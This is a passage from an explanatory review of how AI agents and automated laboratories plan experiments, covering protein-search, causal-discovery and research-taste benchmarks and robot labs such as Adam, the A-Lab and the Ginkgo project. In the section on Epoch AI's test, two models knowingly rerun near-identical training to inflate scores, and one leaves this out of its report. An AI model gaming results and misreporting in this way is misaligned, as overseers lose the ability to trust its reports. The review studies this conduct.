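A language model can also use results indirectly, by adjusting the statistical model that chooses the experiments. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (November 2026), Zeng and Luo tested whether the language model needs to keep making these adjustments after every round.

They replayed 36 experiments in which laboratories had measured thousands of variants of a protein, each with a single change. The system started with measurements of 96 variants, one laboratory plate's worth, and received 96 more in each of six rounds. A statistical model predicted how well the untested variants would work. Claude Opus 5 read a report on that model's errors and proposed changes to its settings, including the acquisition rule. For most types of settings change, the system kept a change only if it improved predictions on the existing data.

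Zeng and Luo compared a version in which Opus 5 used feedback to revise the settings after every round with one in which it made a single recommendation in the first round. They scored how well each version ranked variants that neither had tested, using a measure based on rank correlation. The version with repeated feedback scored 0.590, and the version with a single recommendation scored 0.600. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how many of the best variants each identified, they scored 0.391 and 0.390, respectively.

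These results show no detectable advantage for repeated feedback, but they don't prove that the two versions are equally good. To prove that, researchers have to decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, then find that the whole range of plausible differences falls within that limit. Zeng and Luo set the limit at 0.02 on the ranking score for their main comparison, between full control by Opus 5 and random changes to the settings. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.034 to +0.018, so they could establish neither an advantage nor equivalence.

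The interval for repeated feedback compared with one recommendation ran from −0.028 to +0.007. By the same standard, repeated feedback might have harmed the ranking somewhat, but a large benefit is unlikely. For finding the best variants, the interval ran from −0.012 to +0.013. A gain of 0.013 would matter, since full control by Opus 5 beat random changes by only 0.032 on this measure.

The version with one recommendation still refitted its statistical model to the new measurements after every round and could use them to choose the next batch, so even a proof of equivalence would not have shown that results are useless. The comparison shows only that Opus 5 added little by reading the results again once it had set up a method that used them.

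Opus 5 did help in some arrangements. When the variants to measure were chosen at random, its changes to the statistical model improved the ranking score by 0.043 compared with leaving the model's settings unchanged, and they helped in 31 of the 36 experiments. Zeng and Luo did not test a one-time recommendation in that arrangement, so repeated feedback may have contributed to the gain. When Opus 5 controlled only the acquisition rule, it did no better than a fixed upper confidence bound rule.

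### More informative feedback

The language model in a search may get too little information to learn from. A hit-or-miss result carries at most one bit, and a single score for a whole round doesn't show what went wrong. Zeng and Luo tested this by replacing their full error report with one number, and the ranking score changed by only 0.0006.

In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in optics. They gave language models three tasks: shaping a beam of light, measuring an object's three-dimensional shape by projecting patterns onto it, and reconstructing a surface from interference fringes. The models worked in detailed simulations of the instruments. At each step they chose an action, such as projecting another pattern, and received feedback.

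Some runs returned only a performance score. Others also returned what the paper calls residuals, which measure how far the experiment departs from particular physical conditions. In the shape-measuring task, for example, residuals indicated which depth measurements were unusable and whether part of the object was still missing. Xu and colleagues judged real progress against a correct answer that the models never saw.

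When the models saw only the score, between 23.6% and 39.0% of their decisions, depending on the task, raised the score without improving the real result. That share fell to between 0.9% and 1.9% when the same models also saw residuals, with the same available actions and budgets. In the shape-measuring task, the models chose the most useful action in 34% of decisions with residuals, up from 2% without them.

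This misleading progress matters in a long series of experiments because each apparent improvement influences the next choice. In a separate test on 270 problems, the models with residuals reached the target and stayed there 75.8% of the time, compared with 33.9% to 60.1% for four simpler strategies. One of these strategies gave the models meaningless numbers in the same format as the residuals, much like the scrambled results in the gene searches, so the benefit came from what the residuals measured and not from the extra numbers alone.

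The optics results probably differ from the protein study's because the optics score left out more of what mattered. Zeng and Luo's score measured how well the statistical model ranked variants, which was close to what they wanted to improve. In the optics tasks, the score could rise while an important physical condition remained unmet. Extra feedback is more useful in that situation, especially if it points to an action that would fix the problem.

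The gene searches fall in between. Wainrib and colleagues tried a richer version of their system, which showed the model the ten image features that each gene had changed most. It also kept a written list of hypotheses, which the model could mark as active, weakened or abandoned. In one search, hits from apparently unrelated pathways had all changed the texture of the nucleus in the same way. The model concluded that these genes stopped cells partway through division, and looked for others that might do the same.

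This version found 31.4 hits on average, and the simpler one found 29.3. The improvement was consistent but small, partly because a list of hits and misses was already enough to find most members of a protein complex. When Edwards and colleagues tried the same design on their own screens, it scored 2.76 times chance, lower than eight of the ten language models they tested without it. Their data recorded only hits and misses, so the design had no image features to use.

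Richer feedback can also make the language model less necessary. Xu and colleagues gave the same residuals to a fixed rule for ranking the possible actions. The language models still outperformed this rule and other strong methods mainly when experimental conditions had shifted from the familiar ones.

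## How well do AI agents plan a whole series of experiments?

In a gene search, every experiment has the same form, and the model only has to choose which genes to test next. A researcher usually also has to decide what to vary, what to hold fixed, how many samples to take and when to stop. Several groups tested AI agents on these decisions in 2026. In one test, most errors came from agents that never ran the right kind of experiment. In another, the best agent worked more efficiently than human experts.

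### Finding causes on a budget

Suppose advertising raises a website's sales only by bringing in visitors, who then buy things. If each extra advert brings two visitors and each visitor spends £3, adding one advert will raise sales by £6. This experiment doesn't show whether advertising affects sales directly or only through the number of visitors. To find out, the experimenter needs a controlled comparison, which adds the advert while holding the number of visitors fixed. Sales then stay the same, so advertising is not a direct cause.

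*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simulated problems of this kind. Each problem has an outcome and several variables with random names, so an agent can't rely on what it has read. The agent must find every variable that directly affects the outcome and estimate the size of each effect. It has a budget for two kinds of data. Observations use little of the budget and show all the variables as they naturally occur. Experiments use more, and let the agent set chosen variables to chosen values in two randomly selected groups.

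Thirteen models from five companies made 6,727 attempts. In 3,802, all effects were linear, so doubling the change in a variable doubled its effect. In the other 2,925, the direct effects on the outcome could follow curves, and the agent had to work out their shape. Liu and colleagues traced each wrong answer to the first faulty step. They attributed 94.4% of the errors in linear problems and 84.5% in nonlinear ones to the design of the experiments, where the agent had never tested the variable, had let other variables change at the same time, or had used too few samples.

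Smaller tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 support this diagnosis. Liu and colleagues gave the model the results of a ready-made experiment on each variable. When those experiments held the other variables fixed, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 problems. When they let the other variables change, it did so in only 9 of 15. The model could still collect more data in both conditions, so it could have run the missing controlled comparisons itself.

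In another 15 problems, Sonnet 4.6 saw the whole network of causes and had to estimate only the size of each effect. It could have found these sizes by varying one cause at a time, but it ran no controlled comparisons.

Sonnet 4.6 also left many variables unsettled at the end, an average of 4.6 when there were 6 variables and 8.5 when there were 18. Its accuracy on the variables it did settle stayed about the same.

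### Data that the agents already had

The 94.4% figure counts only what agents learned from experiments, not what they could learn from the observations they had collected. Observations are often enough in these problems because every variable is visible, so an agent can use regression, a standard statistical method, to separate one variable's direct effect from the effects of the others.

Liu and colleagues ran this regression themselves on data that agents had collected in linear problems. In 80% of the attempts they could check, the agent had enough data to identify the causes. In those attempts, the regression gave the right answer for 2,780 of the 2,950 variables that the agents had got wrong.

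If these cases count as failures of analysis, the share of errors due to experimental design falls from 94% to 31%. Liu and colleagues treat 31% as an extreme because the agents never ran the regression. But it is hard to blame the choice of experiments for an error when no further experiment was needed.

A simple script that used only observations and ran the regression found exactly the right causes in 296 of 300 trials. Six language models working on the same five networks succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, with a median budget more than eight times the script's. The agents' failures show weak planning and analysis, but not that the problems required a series of experiments, since one batch of observations and the right calculation would have solved them. Experiments would matter more if some causes could not be observed, because regression can then give the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues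 left such problems for later work.

The overall error figures are also a poor guide to how the newest models perform. Most of the errors on linear problems came from Sonnet 4.6, which Liu and colleagues used for many of their detailed tests. On the nonlinear problems, Sonnet 4.6 typically ran no controlled comparisons, while its successor, Sonnet 5, typically ran eight. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically ran nine and estimated the effects more accurately than any other model. On a fixed set of linear problems, Astra found exactly the right causes every time.

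On a harder set of problems, Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 91% of the time, while its larger but older Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 36% of the time. However, each model had its own selection of 11 problems. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's size or price tier is a poor guide to how well it plans experiments. The difference in age may explain part of the gap.

### More money or better instructions

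Agents succeeded much more often with a larger budget, but not because they designed better experiments. On linear problems, a budget 125 times larger raised the success rate from 17% to 78%. The agent ran no controlled comparisons on the smaller budgets, and ran at least one in only 15% of attempts on the largest.

The extra money let it test more variables, and the share of its errors that involved variables it had never tested fell from 90% on the smallest budget to zero on the largest. Of the 16 errors that remained, 13 came from experiments that let other variables change. Such experiments do little harm when no variable acts through another, so an agent can often reach the right answer without a controlled comparison.

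An agent with four basic statistical tools did better on the smallest budget than an agent without them did on the largest, because the tools helped it use observations that took up little of the budget. Tools for checking a proposed network of causes made no difference, since the agent rarely had a well-supported network to check.

On nonlinear problems, the same increase in budget did change how the agents experimented, raising the median number of controlled comparisons from 4 to 14. It also raised their success rate from 10% to 73%. But even on these problems, a scripted method succeeded 82% of the time on the smallest budget.

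Liu and colleagues also limited how many samples an agent could buy at once. The success rate rose from 21% to 64%, and the share of attempts with a controlled comparison from 22% to 73%. The best limit was seven samples, close to the 6.6 that a controlled comparison needed. They think the limit helped by setting a sensible sample size for the agent.

Written instructions also got models to run controlled comparisons. Three models that never ran them on their own ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per problem when given a step-by-step procedure, and succeeded on 87%, 73% and 40% of problems. Liu and colleagues stress that all three fell short of Astra's 100%. However, two of the three did better than two other models that ran controlled comparisons without instructions, which succeeded on only 60% and 53%. Models can therefore learn which comparison to run from written instructions, but that knowledge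 is only part of what made Astra better.

### The rules of invented worlds

In these problems, the agent knows from the start that the answer is a list of variables. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) sets a more open task. Rowstron and Chadha, who work at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding agency, built five simulated worlds based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal networks. Each world has about five hidden rules. The rules differ from those on Earth, so what a model has read can mislead it, and it must rely on experiments.

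Their system, Albert, gives the same language model several roles. An "explorer" first takes measurements with the world's instruments. A "theorist" proposes several hypotheses and ways to test them, a "director" picks one, and a "technician" carries out the experiment. The last three steps repeat until 24 hours have passed or the director judges that it has found all the rules.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in any of the other three worlds. Rowstron and Chadha reported in June 2026 that scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

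The scoring favours the models in two ways. It counts only the best of three runs in each world, and it doesn't penalise a theory for including wrong rules. If a model finds all the rules in 30% of its runs, its best of three will find them all 66% of the time. A laboratory working on a real question has no answer key to show which of three theories is best, or which rules in that theory are true.

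### An alloy with 40 ingredients

Rowstron and Chadha also tested Albert on a problem with a clear goal but a large search space. The agent had to mix 40 ingredients to make the best possible material. Each experiment gave noisy measurements of four properties, such as hardness and conductivity. The final score depended on the true quality of the chosen material, with a penalty for every experiment after the first 15.

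When the agents could write their own programs, they differed widely in how they planned this search. Gemini 3.1 used about 159 experiments on average, and GPT-5.4 used about 35. Gemini tended to fit statistical models to the whole space of recipes and search very large numbers of candidates. It found the best materials on average, but its programs often ran out of time or memory. GPT-5.4 usually kept the best recipe from its 15 free experiments and tested small changes to it. In one run, it stopped after 21 experiments.

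The wide search is better if experiments are cheap, because it finds better materials. If each experiment takes a week, saving more than 100 of them may be worth more than the improvement in materials.

Rowstron and Chadha found surprisingly little automatic benefit from letting agents write programs or pass general lessons from one run to the next. Some agents used up their budget on debugging, or mistook a lucky measurement for a real improvement. For comparison, the researchers studied the problem themselves and then built an optimiser by hand. Such a program is a natural choice when the goal and the ingredients are fixed. Rowstron and Chadha suggest that agents could be more useful in research where the instruments, the constraints or even the goal change along the way.

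### Comparing agents with human researchers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares agents directly with people. It is designed to measure researchers' taste in experiments separately from their programming skill. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts.

The model being tested acts as the Researcher and describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the results without interpreting them. The Researcher reads the report and decides what to try next. It has 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and can run only one experiment at a time.

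Twenty-four human experts took the Researcher's role under the same conditions. Many had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They could read about the field beforehand but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's average over six runs with the best human attempt at each task, which is a demanding standard.

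Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the experimental computing time a human expert needs to reach a result divided by the time another researcher needs to reach the same result. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model never reaches the expert's score, the calculation uses the model's own final score. OpenAI's older model o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, which means that an expert could match in about 3 hours what o1 achieved in 40. When a model was far above or below the human level, they compared it with the expert in stages, through models of intermediate ability.

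The table shows some of the results. A final score of 1 matches the best human attempt, and 0 matches a deliberately weak starting solution.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
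| Best human expert | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 | 23 |

Opus 5.5 was more efficient than the experts, although the interval is wide because a model's multiplier can vary enormously from task to task. Its runs cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for a human run, including the expert's pay.

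Separating the two roles does not seem to have hurt the models' performance. When Opus 4.8 filled both roles, its multiplier was 0.80, which was not statistically different from its 0.84 as Researcher only.

### Fast growth in efficiency, slower growth in results

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with about every 14 months before then. Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

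Part of this difference is arithmetic. Suppose that each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to a researcher's score, and that a new model always scores 0.1 higher than an old one in the same time. The new model then matches the old one in half the time, which doubles its multiplier. But if the old model finishes with a score of 1.0, the new one finishes with 1.1, which is only 10% better. The new model would therefore help a laboratory much more if it wants to reach a particular result sooner than if it wants the best result it can get in 40 hours.

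Newer models are also better able to keep making progress through a long series of experiments. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their solution after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often settled on their first working solution and spent the remaining time adjusting its settings.

The multiplier applies to serial computing time, because each run has one chip and does one experiment at a time. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. More time allows more rounds of experiments, as in the slower plans for the antibiotic search, while more chips allow only larger batches. AI companies run many experiments in parallel, and Jaffe and Sherburn think models' efficiency with parallel computing is probably growing even faster, though they didn't measure it.

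The multiplier may also be lower when measurements are slow and noisy, as in some biological laboratories, because a researcher then has far fewer chances to recover from a badly chosen experiment. Opus 5.5's experiments, by contrast, took less than two hours of computing time each on average, and the scoring was quick and precise.

### Habits that still set experts apart

In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation.

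Experts also usually changed one thing per experiment. Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into each experiment, in effect replacing several rounds with one batch. It therefore rarely gave up on an idea partway through, cancelling fewer than one experiment per run compared with the experts' five or so. The experts also monitored their experiments more closely. They asked a median of 28 questions per run to an assistant that reported on the Coder's progress. The models asked none in almost a third of their runs, and a median of four in the rest.

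The leading models lacked these habits but still outscored the experts. The habits may matter less when measurements are precise, or the models might do even better if they adopted them. One result points towards the second explanation. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while an experiment ran, instead of just waiting. It often began to write down numerical predictions and to state in advance what would make it stop an experiment. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before, but the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement.

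Good predictions could reduce the number of experiments needed, since there is little reason to run one whose result is already clear. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The baseline was a crude guess that each score would equal the previous one. The models had closed about half the gap between the baseline's accuracy and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

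### When nobody supplies a score

In the main TasteVal tests, the Researcher knows the scoring rule and can see a score for each solution it tries. Real research often has neither. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same criticism of evaluations of AI researchers in general, describing them as limited to narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and the rule behind it in four of the tasks to test how much the score matters. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, since the experts had worked with the score. Both multipliers fell by a similar proportion, so there is no sign that models are improving more slowly on tasks without a score.

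The models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched how it guessed the researchers would judge its work. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. A poor measure can mislead a model for many rounds, as in the optics tasks. Designing a good measure is therefore part of planning a series of experiments, but most benchmarks provide one to the agent.

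### Three thousand hours without a good new method

TasteVal rewards good use of existing methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI Researchers submitted, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' solutions contained no new components either. The better solutions mostly combined known methods, which was enough to score highly within 40 hours.

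*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that did require a new idea. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times as many as in a TasteVal run, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the models' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

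On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye estimate 15% after accounting for the extra time. The improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models then used further experiments to make their results look better. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones, and their records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. The best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by chance alone. The strongest experts in TasteVal measured the same random variation to avoid being misled by it. Sol's final report didn't mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

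These results show that a large budget for experiments cannot make up for a lack of good ideas. They are weaker evidence that the models are worse than human researchers, because Epoch AI compared the models with a published success, and many human projects of the same size would also fail to find an equally good method. The test also covers only one invention.

The agents lacked more than good ideas. Owen and Bye also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human method in their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several negative results. The method had worked for its inventors, so Fable 5.1 had probably implemented it incorrectly. A more careful researcher would have checked for that before giving up.

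## How do closed-loop laboratories work, and what have they found?

The agents in these tests experimented on software, where a program can carry out every step. A closed-loop laboratory automates experiments on physical materials in the same way. Researchers have been building such laboratories for more than twenty years, and many of the laboratories have found better results in later rounds of experiments than in the first.

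Finding the best mixture after the first round doesn't prove that feedback was responsible. If a laboratory tests random mixtures in ten equal rounds and ignores every result, there is a 90% chance that its best mixture will come after the first round. To show that feedback helped, a laboratory also has to test an equal number of mixtures chosen in advance, and very few have done so.

### One plate in Boston

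Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a recent closed-loop laboratory in detail in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the experiments, and machines at Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston ran them. The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria) instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the brightness of a mixture to determine how much protein it has made.

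The experiments took place on plastic plates with 384 small wells. The table follows one plate through the laboratory.

| Step | Software and machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | GPT-5 designed 78 recipes, each for four wells | Set the goal and listed the available ingredients |
| Translation | A program rejected impossible designs, and other code turned the rest into machine instructions | Wrote the code and all the machine protocols |
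| Handling | Dispensers put 20 microlitres in each well, and robotic arms moved the plate between machines | Prepared, loaded and unloaded the supplies |
| Measurement | A plate reader measured the glow after about 20 hours at 30 °C | Made the reference samples and retested the best recipes by hand in small tubes |
| Interpretation | Software converted brightness into grams of protein per litre, and GPT-5 wrote notes on the patterns | Fixed the causes of unreliable readings |
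| Update | GPT-5 used the results to design more plates | Bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |

GPT-5 filled in a form that listed the volume of each ingredient in each well, and never controlled the machines directly. A program then checked that the volumes were possible and the ingredients were in stock. The team asked for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed this check.

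Only two of 480 plates turned out to have a fundamental flaw after the machines had run them. In one, GPT-5 had tried to reduce a compulsory ingredient to make room for others, so the wells received too much liquid. In the other, it had made a mistake converting units, and every well contained only two sugars, glucose and ribose.

People did more of the interpretation than the word "autonomous" suggests. In the first round, GPT-5 noted that wells with the same recipe often gave very different readings, with a standard deviation above 40% of the average. It couldn't inspect the ingredients itself, so Ginkgo's staff tested them by hand, diluted some so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

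In the last step, GPT-5 read the results and proposed more recipes without an explicit acquisition rule or the calculated predictions and uncertainties used in Bayesian optimisation. Older closed-loop laboratories specified this step much more exactly.

### Adam and the yeast genes

The computer scientist Ross King led one of the first closed-loop projects. In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) tested an early version of the system later known as Adam. It had to work out which yeast genes control which steps in making certain amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

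Suppose yeast turns chemical A into B, B into C, and C into an amino acid that it needs, and that a different gene controls each step. A strain that lacks the gene for the second step can grow if it is given C, but not if it is given B. Each experiment therefore tests whether a particular strain grows when given a particular chemical. The software predicted the outcome under every possible assignment of genes to steps. After each result, it discarded any assignments the result contradicted, then picked the next experiment to minimize the expected cost of finding the correct one.

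King and colleagues found that, for the same accuracy, always choosing the cheapest experiment cost three times as much as this method, and choosing at random cost a hundred times as much. The robot's choices were about as good as those of people given the same task.

The hundredfold figure probably owes a lot to prices, since an experimenter who chooses at random will sometimes buy very expensive chemicals. The threefold figure is more informative because its baseline, running experiments in order of price, doesn't depend on results and so is close to a fixed design. It isn't a good one, though, and a fixed design that balanced price against information might have closed part of the gap. The team also scored the robot against a pathway biologists had already worked out, so the test was a rediscovery.

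Adam went on to find things that biologists didn't know. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), King, Rowland and colleagues gave it a model of yeast metabolism that included 13 enzymes with no known gene. Adam looked for yeast genes that resemble the genes for those enzymes in other species, and formed 20 hypotheses about which genes encode the enzymes. It could start more than a thousand growth experiments a day, each lasting up to five days. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the results supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. By chance alone, 20 tests at that threshold would produce about one false positive. The team then confirmed Adam's conclusions about one of the enzymes with manual experiments.

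These discoveries were small but real, but they are weak evidence that feedback helps. Adam had compiled its candidates from existing databases before the first growth test. King and colleagues reported how many hypotheses were confirmed, not the progress made in each round, and did not test a fixed design. Most of the hypotheses concerned different enzymes, so a result for one had little bearing on the others, and a fixed design would probably have found most of the same genes.

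### Liverpool's mobile chemist

Adam's machines stood in fixed places and handled one kind of experiment. At the University of Liverpool, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) built a robot that could drive between ordinary laboratory instruments and operate them with its arm. In *A mobile robotic chemist*, they used it to look for mixtures that produce hydrogen from water under light. The robot varied ten quantities, and a form of Bayesian optimisation chose the mixtures in batches of 16. It tested 688 mixtures over 43 rounds in eight days.

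The best mixture produced hydrogen six times as fast as the starting one, but this doesn't show how well 688 mixtures chosen in advance would have done. Even with only three possible amounts of each ingredient, there would be 59,049 combinations, and a fixed design could have covered about 1% of them. It might still have done well if each ingredient helps or harms by about the same amount whatever else is in the mixture, because a well-spread sample would then show which ingredients to keep. Feedback helps more if the ingredients interact strongly.

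The search tuned a known process. People had chosen the catalyst and the ingredients, each for a chemical reason, and the robot found which ingredients helped and in what amounts. This was useful because several plausible ingredients did nothing or made the mixture worse.

The Liverpool group's newer robot works on a later stage of drug and pesticide development. In *A mobile robotic process chemist*, Brass, Veeramani and colleagues (2026) found that the robot's reactions matched a human chemist's in yield and purity. They estimate from its timings that a robot running several reactors around the clock could complete up to 12 times as many reactions a week. This would increase the number of experiments regardless of who or what chose them.

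### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

The best-known closed-loop laboratory is probably the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes solid materials from powders. Robots mix the powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the products with X-rays, and each result informs the next experiment (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). People set the direction of the research and refine the machines.

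Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) that the A-Lab made 41 of its 58 target compounds in 17 days. Calculations had predicted that most of the 58 would be stable. The researchers described the 41 compounds as novel.

Models trained on published recipes gave the A-Lab up to five initial recipes for each compound. These recipes produced 35 of the 41 compounds. When they failed or gave a low yield, the software used the results to choose new recipes. It recorded which pairs of powders had reacted and what they had formed. Some of these intermediate products are so stable that they hardly react further, so the software looked for recipes that would avoid them.

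This second stage produced the other six compounds, out of 23 for which the first recipes had failed. By the original count, recipes based on the literature accounted for 85% of the successes, and feedback fixed about a quarter of the failures. More recipes chosen in advance might also have produced some of those six compounds, but the team did not test this.

Other chemists soon questioned the A-Lab's reported successes. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the products one by one and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials.

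They objected to how the software read the X-ray scans. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the arrangement of its atoms, and the software identified each product by comparing its pattern with those expected from candidate structures. In the predicted compounds, every element had its own fixed places in the crystal, but in real materials similar elements often share places at random, which can produce almost the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues argued that about two-thirds of the claimed materials were probably already known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They also found that automated analysis of such scans was not yet reliable.

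The A-Lab's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied in *Author Correction* that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the other 40 scans by hand, and independent reviewers assessed this work. The reanalysis confirmed the software's conclusion in 36 cases and left four undecided, so the corrected result is 36 compounds out of 57.

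The correction defends most of the identifications but drops the claim of discovery. The remaining result is that the A-Lab could make many compounds without having a recipe for them in its training data. This ability is useful, but much of the original excitement was about discovery.

A misread scan also affects later rounds, because it can lead the software to stop trying recipes for a compound it hasn't made or to keep trying them for one it has. The chemical engineer Connor Coley cites the A-Lab as an example of how hard it can be to understand the results of even a successful reaction. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, Coley (2026) argues that such a laboratory should be judged by how much it speeds up learning, not by how many experiments it performs.

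### Cheaper protein in six rounds

The project by OpenAI and Ginkgo included far more experiments than the others. It ran for six months, and its cheapest recipe made the test protein for $422 per gram. The previous record, which Olsen and colleagues published in August 2025, was $698 per gram. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes this 40% reduction to closed-loop experimentation.

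The table shows what happened in each round. Cost is per litre of the mixture, and yield is the protein it produces.

| Round | Recipes tested | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked from memory alone | Starting point |
| 2 | 1,656 | Results of round 1 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 3 | 3,586 | Some of the ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
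| 4 | 3,211 | Better lysate, new DNA, internet access, analysis tools, more detailed data and the paper by Olsen and colleagues | Large improvement in both |
| 5 | 4,244 | Results of round 4 | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 6 | 7,809 | A different way of scoring GPT-5's designs | Similar cost, much higher yield |

These counts add up to 28,008 recipes, but the paper gives a total of 29,527 for the six rounds and 36,000 for the whole project. The paper shows the best cost per gram in each round only in a chart, where it falls every round.

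It isn't clear how much of the improvement after the first round came from feedback. The largest jump was in round 4, when the team changed at least six things at once. One change was a better lysate, which makes more protein from the same recipe. Another was the paper by Olsen and colleagues, which gave GPT-5 the best recipe published by then. Smith and colleagues credit the changes together and don't separate their effects. Rerunning the best round 1 recipes with the new lysate and DNA would have shown how much of the jump didn't depend on GPT-5's choices.

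Rounds 2 and 5 are better evidence because their main new input was earlier results, and both brought improvements. But Smith and colleagues did not run a fixed design for comparison, so nobody knows what several thousand more recipes from memory would have achieved.

The 40% saving per gram came partly from a 23% cheaper mixture and partly from a higher yield. A litre of the recipe by Olsen and colleagues costs $1,676 and makes 2.4 grams of protein. A litre of the cheapest new recipe makes 3.04 grams at $422 per gram, so it costs about $1,283.

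More than four-fifths of the drop in cost per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, by far the most expensive ingredients. The new recipe contains 25% lysate instead of 30%, and 5 nanomolar DNA instead of 8.7. But the lower amounts were standard for the project, and the machines added them to every well on a plate. GPT-5 contributed by finding cheap ingredients that kept the yield high with less lysate and DNA, though Ginkgo's better lysate may also have helped. To separate the two effects, Ginkgo would have to test the older recipe with its own lysate, but for the main comparison Smith and colleagues used the yield that Olsen and colleagues had published.

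GPT-5 showed good judgement about chemistry. Before it saw the rival paper, it noticed that the building blocks of RNA were a major expense and suggested cheaper substitutes, including several that had been essential to the previous record. These suggestions came more from reading and reasoning than from feedback. In the first three rounds, a second language model ranked GPT-5's designs before the team ran them. The best recipes came from both high-ranked and low-ranked designs, so there was no clear sign that the ranking helped.

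The project tuned a known process for a single protein. When the team tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, six appeared in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory stain, and a more sensitive test detected nine. Smith and colleagues conclude that some proteins may need their own recipes.

Coley calls today's best autonomous laboratories "fenced-in explorers" because they can only consider hypotheses they are equipped to test. For example, GPT-5 suggested enzymes that might recycle the expensive building blocks, but most were not for sale, so the laboratory never tried them.

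### Eve and the follow-up experiment

King's group has added language models to Eve, a robot scientist it originally built for drug discovery. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes the new system, which is at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and studies yeast, as Adam did. The system has run few experiments, but they include a clear case in which a result led to a hypothesis that was not on the original list.

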